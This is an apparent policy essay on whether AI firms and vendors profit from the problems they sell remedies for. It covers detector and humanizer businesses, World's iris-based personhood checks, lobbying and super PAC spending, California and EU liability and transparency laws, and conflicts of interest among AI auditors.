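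As long as AI makers keep their text detectors closed, teachers and editors have to use commercial ones. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram gain from this without having caused it, which is the first grade. Some laws now require makers to provide free detection tools. A free detector for every major model's watermark would take some of the three companies' business, but not all of it, because people can reword a text or use a model that has no watermark.

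### Detectors sold with rewriting tools

Some companies, including QuillBot and Undetectable AI, offer both an AI-text detector and a "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to sound more like a person wrote it. Undetectable AI promotes its humanizer as a way to get past detectors. A customer can paste in an essay, learn that it looks machine-made, and have the same company rewrite it.

Honest writers have a use for both products. Someone who wrote every word may want to know whether a teacher's software will wrongly flag their work, and may rewrite a few sentences to prevent that. Liang and colleagues' results show that people writing in a second language had reason to worry about this. Others want a stiff draft to read better.

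Humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text to disguise it, make the problem worse for everyone who relies on detectors. As more people use them, teachers can trust a clean result less, and schools have more reason to pay for a better detector. In 2025 Turnitin added a feature to recognise text that humanizers had altered. Better detection gives humanizer companies a reason to improve their products, and their customers a reason to keep paying. Turnitin sells only detection, but a company that sells both products can earn from each round of improvements.

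Of the lawful products discussed so far, this pair comes closest to the racket Charles Tilly described, because the seller profits from the fear of detection while making detection less reliable. But Mirai's creators attacked the people they offered to protect, whereas a company that sells a humanizer usually helps a willing customer and harms the teacher or editor who reads the result. On the five-grade scale, selling a tool to defeat detectors counts as causing part of the problem, even if most of the AI text would exist without it.

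A dishonest company could go further by setting its free detector to flag nearly everything, much as Office Depot's PC Health Check did, according to the FTC. An AI detector is even harder for a customer to judge, because writers who know whether a verdict on their own essay is true still don't know whether a teacher's software would give the same result. Researchers could test whether companies do this by running essays that people wrote before 2022 through each detector and comparing the false-alarm rates of companies that sell humanizers with those of companies that don't.

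### World's proof of personhood

Identity checks examine accounts instead of text. World, a project run by the company Tools for Humanity, tries to establish that each account belongs to a different human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company with Alex Blania in 2019 and is its chairman.

To register, a person looks into a sphere called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code and checks that the same person has not registered before. The person keeps the credential in an app on their phone. A website can use the app to confirm that a unique human is behind an account without learning who it is. Tools for Humanity says it encrypts the biometric data, sends it to the person's device and then deletes it. Several European countries temporarily restricted the project over privacy concerns. Nearly 18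 million people had registered by June 2026, according to *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026).

People don't pay for the credential, and many have received World's cryptocurrency for signing up. World plans to charge fees to the apps that rely on its checks, so it would earn more as more apps needed to tell people from bots. It also reserved about a quarter of its cryptocurrency for Tools for Humanity and the company's staff and investors, and they all gain if wider use of the system raises the price. Zoom, Docusign and the dating app Tinder have announced support for parts of the system.

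World's income therefore depends on a problem that OpenAI's products can make worse. Birchall describes this as selling the cure after creating the disease, and notes that OpenAI released a more convincing image generator shortly before the article appeared. Tools for Humanity has replied that Altman's two roles are the opposite of a conflict of interest. On this view, a person who can see what AI will do to the internet is right to prepare a defence early. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told Birchall that he had been sceptical about the Orb until Altman persuaded him that AI would make it much harder to tell what is real.

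Altman has a conflict of interest even if his foresight is genuine and nobody acts badly. He leads one company whose decisions affect how many convincing fakes and bots exist, and chairs another that benefits when there are more of them. Tools for Humanity's reply is better evidence of why he started the project than of how he would decide when the two companies' interests differ.

There are good reasons to doubt that the conflict affects OpenAI much. OpenAI is a far larger business than World, and would risk its customers and reputation if it weakened its safeguards to create demand for the Orb. Bots were also a serious problem before generative AI. Traina offers World's ticketing product as a solution to what happened when tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale in November 2022 and Ticketmaster's website received 3.5 billion requests in a day. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two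 weeks later. OpenAI could not end this problem by changing its models, because fraudsters can use other companies' models or simple programs without AI.

OpenAI could favour World in less damaging ways, for example by making World's credential the easiest way to prove personhood in ChatGPT while leaving competing credentials awkward to use. That would be closer to blocking someone else's fix. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, so World belongs in the first grade for now, but there is an unusually strong reason to watch what World's chairman does at OpenAI.

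Companies such as Persona and Jumio, which compare a customer's face with an identity document, also gain when fakes improve. They don't build the leading AI models, so they have little control over how good the fakes get. They can still exaggerate the danger, or lobby for age-check laws that would bring them customers even if fraud fell.

Whether these businesses face a cheaper alternative depends on what a website operator needs to know. A passkey, a login credential stored on a phone or computer, is free for users and shows that someone controls a particular device, but it can't rule out one person running thousands of accounts. A ticket seller could limit purchases per payment card, which would stop many bots without photographing anyone's eyes. A government could issue a free digital credential based on its existing records. To replace the Orb, that credential would have to prove that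 its holder is a unique person without revealing which one, and people without official papers would still need another way to prove they are unique.

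## Lobbying records: do AI firms seek rules that keep their products needed?

If a law makes websites use identity checks, a company that sells those checks can gain customers even if fraud does not rise. Two well-known economic models explain how a rule can earn money for the firms that ask for it, even when they have to obey it themselves.

### Two ways to profit from a rule

Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the first model in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule burdens competitors more heavily and prices rise by more than the firm's costs do. Competitors only have to charge more or sell less, not go bankrupt.

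Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. A developer with 100 million subscribers pays 10 cents per subscriber, while one with 5 million pays $2. If the small developers were only breaking even, they would have to raise their yearly prices by $2 or close. The large developer could then also charge $2 more and, if it kept all its customers, earn an extra $190 million a year after paying for the tests.

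The economist Bruce Yandle described the second model the same year in his article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers never had to defend it in public.

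The Baptists could still be right about Sunday drinking even though bootleggers profit from the ban on sales. But the details of a rule can show whose interests it serves. Bootleggers benefit from a ban on selling alcohol, but they would lose their customers under an effective ban on drinking it.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of behaviour close to the first model. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory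 capture"*.

A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to SB 53 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). This California law, which Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect start-ups. He had already said the company didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", KQED reported in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, though start-ups dispute that such laws spare them, according to Lawfare.

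The exemption is a good answer to the simplest version of the charge. In the example above, it would leave the small developers' costs unchanged while the large one paid $10 million. But a rule can still favour the biggest of the companies it covers. A requirement that cost $10 million would take 1.7% of the revenue of a company earning $600 million a year, but less than 0.02% of Anthropic's, which had reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026. A rule also costs least for companies that already do what it requires, and Anthropic was publishing a safety policy before SB 53 existed.

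Anthropic's response to an earlier and stricter California bill is some evidence against Sacks's view. *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that the company gave SB 1047 only qualified support, and only after legislators had made changes it had helped to influence. Amodei later said that the bill's tests would have been too rigid and soon outdated. A company that mainly wanted to burden its competitors might have welcomed expensive tests, although these would have cost Anthropic money too.

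The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then wrote that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compares AI rules with food-safety rules, which are probably easier for big restaurant chains to follow than for small restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. An advantage for large firms is therefore a real drawback of regulation, but it need not lead to a monopoly or outweigh the benefits.

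If Sacks were right about Anthropic's strategy, the company would be using the law to win a larger share of the market. That also differs from entrenchment, because SB 53 doesn't oblige anyone to buy a safety product from Anthropic, and publishing safety protocols doesn't make AI more dangerous. Only his claim of fear-mongering belongs on the five-grade scale, under exaggeration. Sam Altman made much the same accusation in his "bomb shelter" joke.

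### Casper's objection to technical answers

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2025 that the leading AI companies admit their technology could cause a catastrophe but present the danger mainly as a problem of technical alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. This framing is convenient for the companies, because the research they say will prevent disaster also gives them products potentially worth trillions of dollars. It also draws attention to what the AI might do and away from the companies' own power.

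Casper compares AI with nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their owners want and are dangerous anyway. An AI system that obeyed its operator perfectly could still do great harm if the operator was malicious or careless. Casper therefore wants more effort put into government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters. Sacks thinks companies exaggerate the danger to get more regulation, whereas Casper thinks the way they describe the danger makes regulation seem less important than it is.

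Other researchers replied that alignment can be necessary without being sufficient, just as secure laboratories for dangerous viruses are worth inventing even though some scientists will work without them. They also pointed out that many people who work on alignment argue publicly for better governance. Casper also offers a more innocent explanation, that the field attracts technically trained people who prefer well-defined technical problems.

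Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that at least one company wants some legal duties. But the law mainly requires developers to publish their own protocols, so they still decide how to make their systems safe. The companies gain from the technical view of safety that Casper describes, but that isn't evidence they adopted it to sell more products.

### Who pays for rules and who pays against them

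Before AI companies spent heavily on elections, experts worried more about weak rules than excessive ones. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study linked to the research organisation RAND. The specialists' main fear was that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

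These numbers reflect what a small group of experts considered important and don't measure how often companies succeeded. The study covers only American policy and relies on the interviewees' judgement rather than companies' internal records.

Spending disclosures provide newer evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

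Like Intuit's lobbying totals, these figures don't separate spending by purpose. A dollar Anthropic spends asking for a safety law counts the same as a dollar another company spends opposing it. Election spending is easier to sort because two rival networks have stated opposite aims. Both work through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates.

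| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei, with $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's campaign for Congress | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

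Most of these details come from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic, which gave $20 million, said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. But the company stipulated that the nonprofit could not use its donations on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, so the gift isn't part of the campaign spending.

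Leading the Future had more money. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election.

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more in the most expensive contest, a June Democratic primary in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, a little less than Stan's figures imply. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the closest November races, most Republicans whom either network supported also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, but Leading the Future had put most of its general-election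 money into safe seats.

Leading the Future's backers have a serious argument that obeying many different state laws may be expensive, especially for small companies. Amodei also says he would prefer one national standard, but the two sides disagree about what should happen until one exists. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years without providing federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI was more sympathetic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that year that proposals for such a ban showed how seriously Congress was taking the issue.

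A campaign against safety duties can prolong a danger even if none of its backers sells a remedy. A developer that avoids a duty to test its models saves the cost of the tests, much as Gujarat's factory owners would have saved money if the courts had abolished pollution audits. Saving money is a more ordinary motive than entrenchment, and it may do more harm, because every developer has costs to avoid but only some sell security tools.

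### Age checks and OpenAI's child-safety campaign

Age-verification vendors come closest to Yandle's bootleggers. If a law requires chatbots or websites to check ages, their operators have to build the checks or buy them, so the vendors gain customers no matter how many children the law protects. Their trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, represents them to lawmakers. Lobbying for such a law would not be entrenchment by itself, but it would be if the vendors also opposed a free or less intrusive way to prove age, as Intuit opposed free tax filing.

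The most revealing campaign of 2026, however, was OpenAI's campaign for a ballot measure in California. In October 2025 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a chatbot bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their plans into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, said the act would require age checks, give parents more control, ban advertising aimed at children and prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them.

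The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse these policies without telling them that OpenAI was funding the coalition. OpenAI had pledged $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, and Futurism reports that lawyers working for the company had founded the coalition. The leader of one nonprofit said the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The arrangement closely resembles Yandle's model because the organisations supplied the moral case while a company with money at stake kept its role hidden.

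But OpenAI was not promoting a product it sells. It estimates users' ages with its own software and automatically gives teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. It could still gain from a law requiring what it was already building, because competitors would have to catch up. Altman also chairs the company behind World, which might win business if more websites had to check who their users are. No public evidence shows that this possible benefit influenced OpenAI's campaign.

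Critics suspected a different motive. In March, child-safety and civil society organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the proposal. One of them, EPIC (2026), said it was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. If OpenAI entered the contest to replace a stronger proposal with a weaker one, it was blocking someone else's fix, which is the third grade of conduct. The order of events fits that explanation, but Common Sense Media was willing to write and defend the joint text, which counts against it.

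In September Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law requires age verification, crisis support and parental controls. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*).

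OpenAI helped shape the bill in sometimes tense negotiations and then supported it. OpenAI (2026) used its letter of support to Newsom to promote ChatGPT for Teens, but also endorsed independent audits. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have had reason to oppose the final law, unless it thought the law would pass anyway. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the same law because it doesn't allow users under 18. The exemption makes sense for a law about children, but it also leaves competitors with costs that Anthropic doesn't have to pay.

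Supporters of age checks have strong reasons that don't depend on anyone's profits. A chatbot can't give children extra protection unless it can estimate which users are children. In an April presentation summarised by Better Internet for Kids (2026), OpenAI proposed that chatbots use the safer settings whenever a user's age is uncertain. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said that the country must not repeat its mistake with social media (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator who co-wrote Adam's Law, told reporters that she and her colleagues had all seen the teenage mental health crisis first-hand (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

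Some of these protections don't need an age check. A chatbot trained never to encourage suicide, for example, would protect adults as well as children. Time limits and alerts to parents do need one, because few adults would accept them. For those, a law could let companies check age by any method that works well enough, including free ones. That would guarantee vendors a smaller market than a law requiring identity documents or face scans.

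## Rules that make the maker pay for the fix

A law that requires age checks creates business for the companies that sell them, but lawmakers can also make a danger less profitable. They can make a company pay for the harm its product causes, or require it to supply the basic remedy for free. Either rule works best on a company that can remove the danger, so such rules matter more for OpenAI or Microsoft than for a start-up that filters other companies' models.

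A ban on charging for repairs has to come with a duty to make them. Otherwise, a company can leave a flaw alone and keep selling a product that guards against it.

### How liability changes the invented example

In the invented example from the theory section, a company earns $3.6 million a year from a security add-on for its flawed AI system. Its 1,000 customers still lose $5.2 million a year to attacks, with $4 million lost by the 400 who don't buy the add-on and $1.2 million by the 600 who do. If the repair is free but buyers can't verify it, the company would earn nothing from it.

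Now suppose the law makes the company repay a share of these losses, called L. The company pays 5.2L million dollars a year in compensation. It also earns less from the add-on, because customers will pay only for protection against the part of a loss they would have to bear themselves. If the price falls in proportion, the add-on brings in 3.6(1 − L) million. The company's yearly gain from leaving the flaw in place, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

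3.6(1 − L) − 5.2L = 3.6 − 8.8L

| Share of losses repaid | Add-on income | Compensation | Gain from keeping the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | None | $3.6 million |
| 25% | $2.7 million | $1.3 million | $1.4 million |
| 41% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | About zero |
| 100% | None | $5.2 million | −$5.2 million |

The company would prefer to make the repair if it had to repay more than about 41% of the losses. Above that level, it would also welcome a free repair by someone else, so it would have no reason to block one. It would also earn less by exaggerating the risk, because a customer who wrongly believed the risk was 20% a year would value the add-on at about $9,400 instead of $16,000.

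These results assume that the same 600 customers keep buying the add-on and that the repair is free. If the repair cost the equivalent of $1 million a year, the share would have to be above 52%. The company might also reduce its payments more cheaply by giving the add-on to the 400 customers who hadn't bought it. If it could do that and still charge the other 600, keeping the flaw would pay until the share reached about 64%.

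Liability is weaker when harm is hard to trace. Suppose the law entitles victims to full repayment, but only three in ten can prove that attackers got in through this flaw. The company then repays 30% of the losses and still gains almost $1 million a year by keeping the flaw.

Attackers may also harm outsiders, such as people whose data they steal. If outsiders can't claim compensation, their losses don't affect the company's decision about the repair. If outsiders lose as much as customers do and can claim the same share of their losses, the share needed to make the repair worthwhile for the company falls from 41% to about 26%.

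### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to extend this kind of liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own laws, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under strict liability, someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that software developers, including AI developers, count as manufacturers.

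A maker can remain responsible for a product after selling it. *Recital 31*, an explanatory passage in a related European Union law on cybersecurity, notes that a manufacturer could be liable if a lack of security updates makes a product unsafe and causes damage. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that, under the directive's definition, a manufacturer still controls a product if it can supply updates for it. Most AI developers can supply updates, so the rule gives them a reason not to hold back a fix.

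But the 1,000 businesses in the invented example could claim nothing, because the directive compensates only people. Even people can't claim for a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites an AI agent from the bank JPMorgan, whose terms make customers bear any losses the agent makes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may therefore face an L close to zero, unless its contracts or national laws provide for more.

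The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) could matter more for consumer chatbots. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, though the company can try to show otherwise. In the example's terms, this raises the share of losses that victims can recover.

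The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue under national rules that require proof of fault, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is deciding who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it and a third deploys the agent. Each can blame the others, and the company that can fix the problem may not be the one the victim sues.

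*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president split in October over whether to revive AI liability rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair for a defect the maker could have found and removed, but less fair for a weakness nobody yet knows how to fix.

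### Free security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

Business customers get more help from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* reproduces the main rule, which requires the maker to distribute available security updates "without delay" and "free of charge". The only exception is for products tailor-made for a business that has agreed to other terms.

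The Act also requires makers to repair flaws promptly, so they can't escape the rule by never writing an update. If the Act covered the company in the invented example, the company would have to repair the flaw for all 1,000 customers and would lose its add-on income. This remedies the holding back of fixes more directly than liability does, because it doesn't depend on what victims can prove.

Most of these duties apply only from 11 December 2027, when the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) takes full effect, but makers have had to report certain problems to the authorities since 11 September 2026. According to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, and must send a final report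 within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available.

The time limit for the last report starts only once there is a repair to report, so a maker that takes a year to fix the flaw can still meet it. Officials can still tell from the earlier reports how long the maker has known about the flaw, which is usually the hardest thing for outsiders to find out.

The Act leaves room for argument over what counts as a repair. Microsoft's premium logs revealed an intrusion but did not fix the flaw behind it, so a duty to provide free updates would not have covered them. The Act also requires products to record activity relevant to security, which comes closer to covering them, but standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act.

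Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty. A developer could keep selling a filter against it while saying that it affects all current models and has no known fix. That may well be true, so regulators would struggle to tell whether the developer was being honest or making an excuse.

### California's free detectors

California has applied the same idea to detection. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies that make generative AI to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to give the public a free tool that recognises them. Legislators postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports.

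On 30 September they replaced parts of it with immediate effect. The main changes, based on Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), are:

| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers with more than 1 million monthly users | Makers of any size whose systems the public can use in California |
| Free tool | The maker's own | The maker's own, or a compatible one from another company |
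| Visible "made with AI" label | Makers must offer users the option | No longer required |

Early compliance was poor. Soon after the law took effect, the publication Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the test images made with its own AI.

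The tools have since become easier to use. Google had limited its SynthID Detector website to selected testers for more than a year, then opened it to everyone on 7 October, a week after the law changed (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The timing suggests the law had some effect, but Google already let people check files through its chatbot, Gemini, and may have planned the release anyway.

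Novak (2026) points out in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the website recognises only media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. A file that passes could still come from another company's AI, so a clean result doesn't prove that a person made it. Rijo (2026) adds in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google bars bulk queries. This makes it harder for someone to test altered files until one passes, but also harder for a newsroom to check thousands of images.

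People can remove the marks with common screenshot tools or image editors, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing in June. They can also put a real photograph through an AI system that adds a mark but changes nothing else, then claim that the photograph is fake. Free detectors are therefore only a partial fix, though they can expose people who don't bother to hide their use of AI.

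The law stops AI companies from keeping these detectors to themselves, another way of holding back a fix. But it does not cover text, so OpenAI and Anthropic can keep restricting their text detectors. It also does not stop anyone from selling a text detector together with a humanizer.

The dispute over visible labels shows how hard it can be to tell whether an industry is weakening a remedy or correcting it. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, called the labels unfeasible and welcomed their removal. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from. But Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, had his own reason for dropping the labels, since people might assume that anything without one was real. TechNet also wanted an exemption for systems sold to businesses, but the final law has none.

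### How these duties can backfire

A company that has to pay for repairs or compensation may raise its prices. In the invented example, it could make up for the lost add-on income by charging each of its 1,000 customers $3,600 more a year. Customers as a group would be better off, because they would pay the same $3.6 million as before but no longer lose $5.2 million to attacks. A customer who faced almost no risk would still be worse off, because they would be paying for protection that only others needed.

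Small makers have a stronger complaint. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026). A violation that lasted a year would cost more than $1.8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford but a start-up might not survive. The original law exempted small makers, but the new version does not. It lets them rely on another company's detector, which should save them most of the cost of building one, but they still have to mark their output.

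Open-source developers may be unable to stop users from removing the code that marks a model's output. California requires a developer to act only if it knows that an identifiable licensee has removed it. The two EU laws exempt open-source software developed and shared outside any business, so a volunteer who maintains a free program doesn't have to pay for its flaws. A company that builds the program into a commercial product can be liable for them instead.

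A maker required to provide a free tool may also comply by providing a bad one. California's law sets no minimum accuracy for detectors. It requires makers to collect user feedback and consider it in "any attempt to improve" the tool, so a maker that never tries to improve it doesn't break this rule. A company that also sold a better detector would have a reason to keep the free one weak, so that more people would buy the paid one (a "damaged goods" strategy). The large AI developers mostly don't sell detectors, so their poor results in August more likely reflect haste or lack of interest.

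Lawmakers could set a minimum accuracy for detection tools. California already requires marks to be compatible with the maker's tool and, as far as is technically feasible, extraordinarily difficult to remove. Even a weak tool has some value if the public can use it, because journalists can then measure how often it fails.

The most worrying side effect is that some duties discourage makers from looking for problems. The EU's 24-hour reporting deadline starts when a maker becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer problems to report. California's duty to act against licensees also depends on what the maker knows. The state explicitly exempts makers from monitoring their licensees, which saves them money but gives them little reason to find out what those licensees are doing.

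Under strict liability, a maker that never looked for a defect owes the same compensation as one that found it and did nothing, so makers can't escape liability by not looking. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to test their products regularly and give outsiders an address for reporting flaws. As AI makes flaws cheaper to find, a company that stops looking runs a growing risk that a researcher or a criminal will find them first.

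## Independent verifiers, free public tools and payment for results

Legal duties on AI developers work only if someone outside the company can check whether it obeys them. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, so lawmakers increasingly want independent experts to do the checking. What those experts report depends on who pays them, who chooses them and who decides what they may see.

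### Auditors who also sell advice

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to Enron's accounts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and certain other services to the listed companies they audit. Auditors may still sell these companies tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

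The ban removes one source of pressure, but the client still pays for the audit. Researchers studying fees from before the ban disagreed about how much harm the other services did. Some found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought a lot of these services, while others found that the auditors were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

AI evaluators can have the same conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organisations that assess the company's models or safety practices: METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and the consulting company Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about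 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. American rules would probably stop an accounting firm with such a partnership from auditing Anthropic's books. The partnership doesn't show that Accenture's evaluations are biased, but a separation rule for AI would make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and being its business partner.

### Licensed verifiers

SB 813, a bill California senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, has since promoted similar bodies elsewhere as "independent verification organisations".

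The legal defence gives developers a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient verifier. In the invented example, if a certificate defeated every claim, the company would bear none of its customers' losses and would gain $3.6 million a year by keeping the flaw, as it did before the law made it liable. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence only if it detected the leniency.

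In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, developers of the most powerful models must hire an outside auditor every year if their yearly revenue is above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay must not depend on the result.

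But the developer still picks the auditor, which can't earn a bonus for a clean report but may hope that one will win it next year's contract. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework, so a company that promises little can pass more easily. The state gets a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

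### What pooled fees would take

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Both ideas resemble the Gujarat experiment, in which random assignment, a central fund and back-checks led pollution auditors to report more truthfully.

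Illinois's emergency management agency will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, and a bigger fee could pay the auditors too. Finding the auditors would be harder. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a few companies train the leading AI models. If three audit firms shared ten developers, each firm would keep auditing the same clients, and its staff might hope to work for them later. A rule against auditors moving straight to a developer would help, though it might also discourage good people from becoming auditors.

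Back-checks would require a second team with the same access as the first. Suppose an auditor could save $1 million by skipping tests, and a second team rechecked one audit in five and always detected the skipped tests. Cheating would be unprofitable only if the auditor lost more than $5 million when caught. A fine that large, or the loss of several years' work, would deter most firms, but it might also bankrupt a small nonprofit that made an honest mistake.

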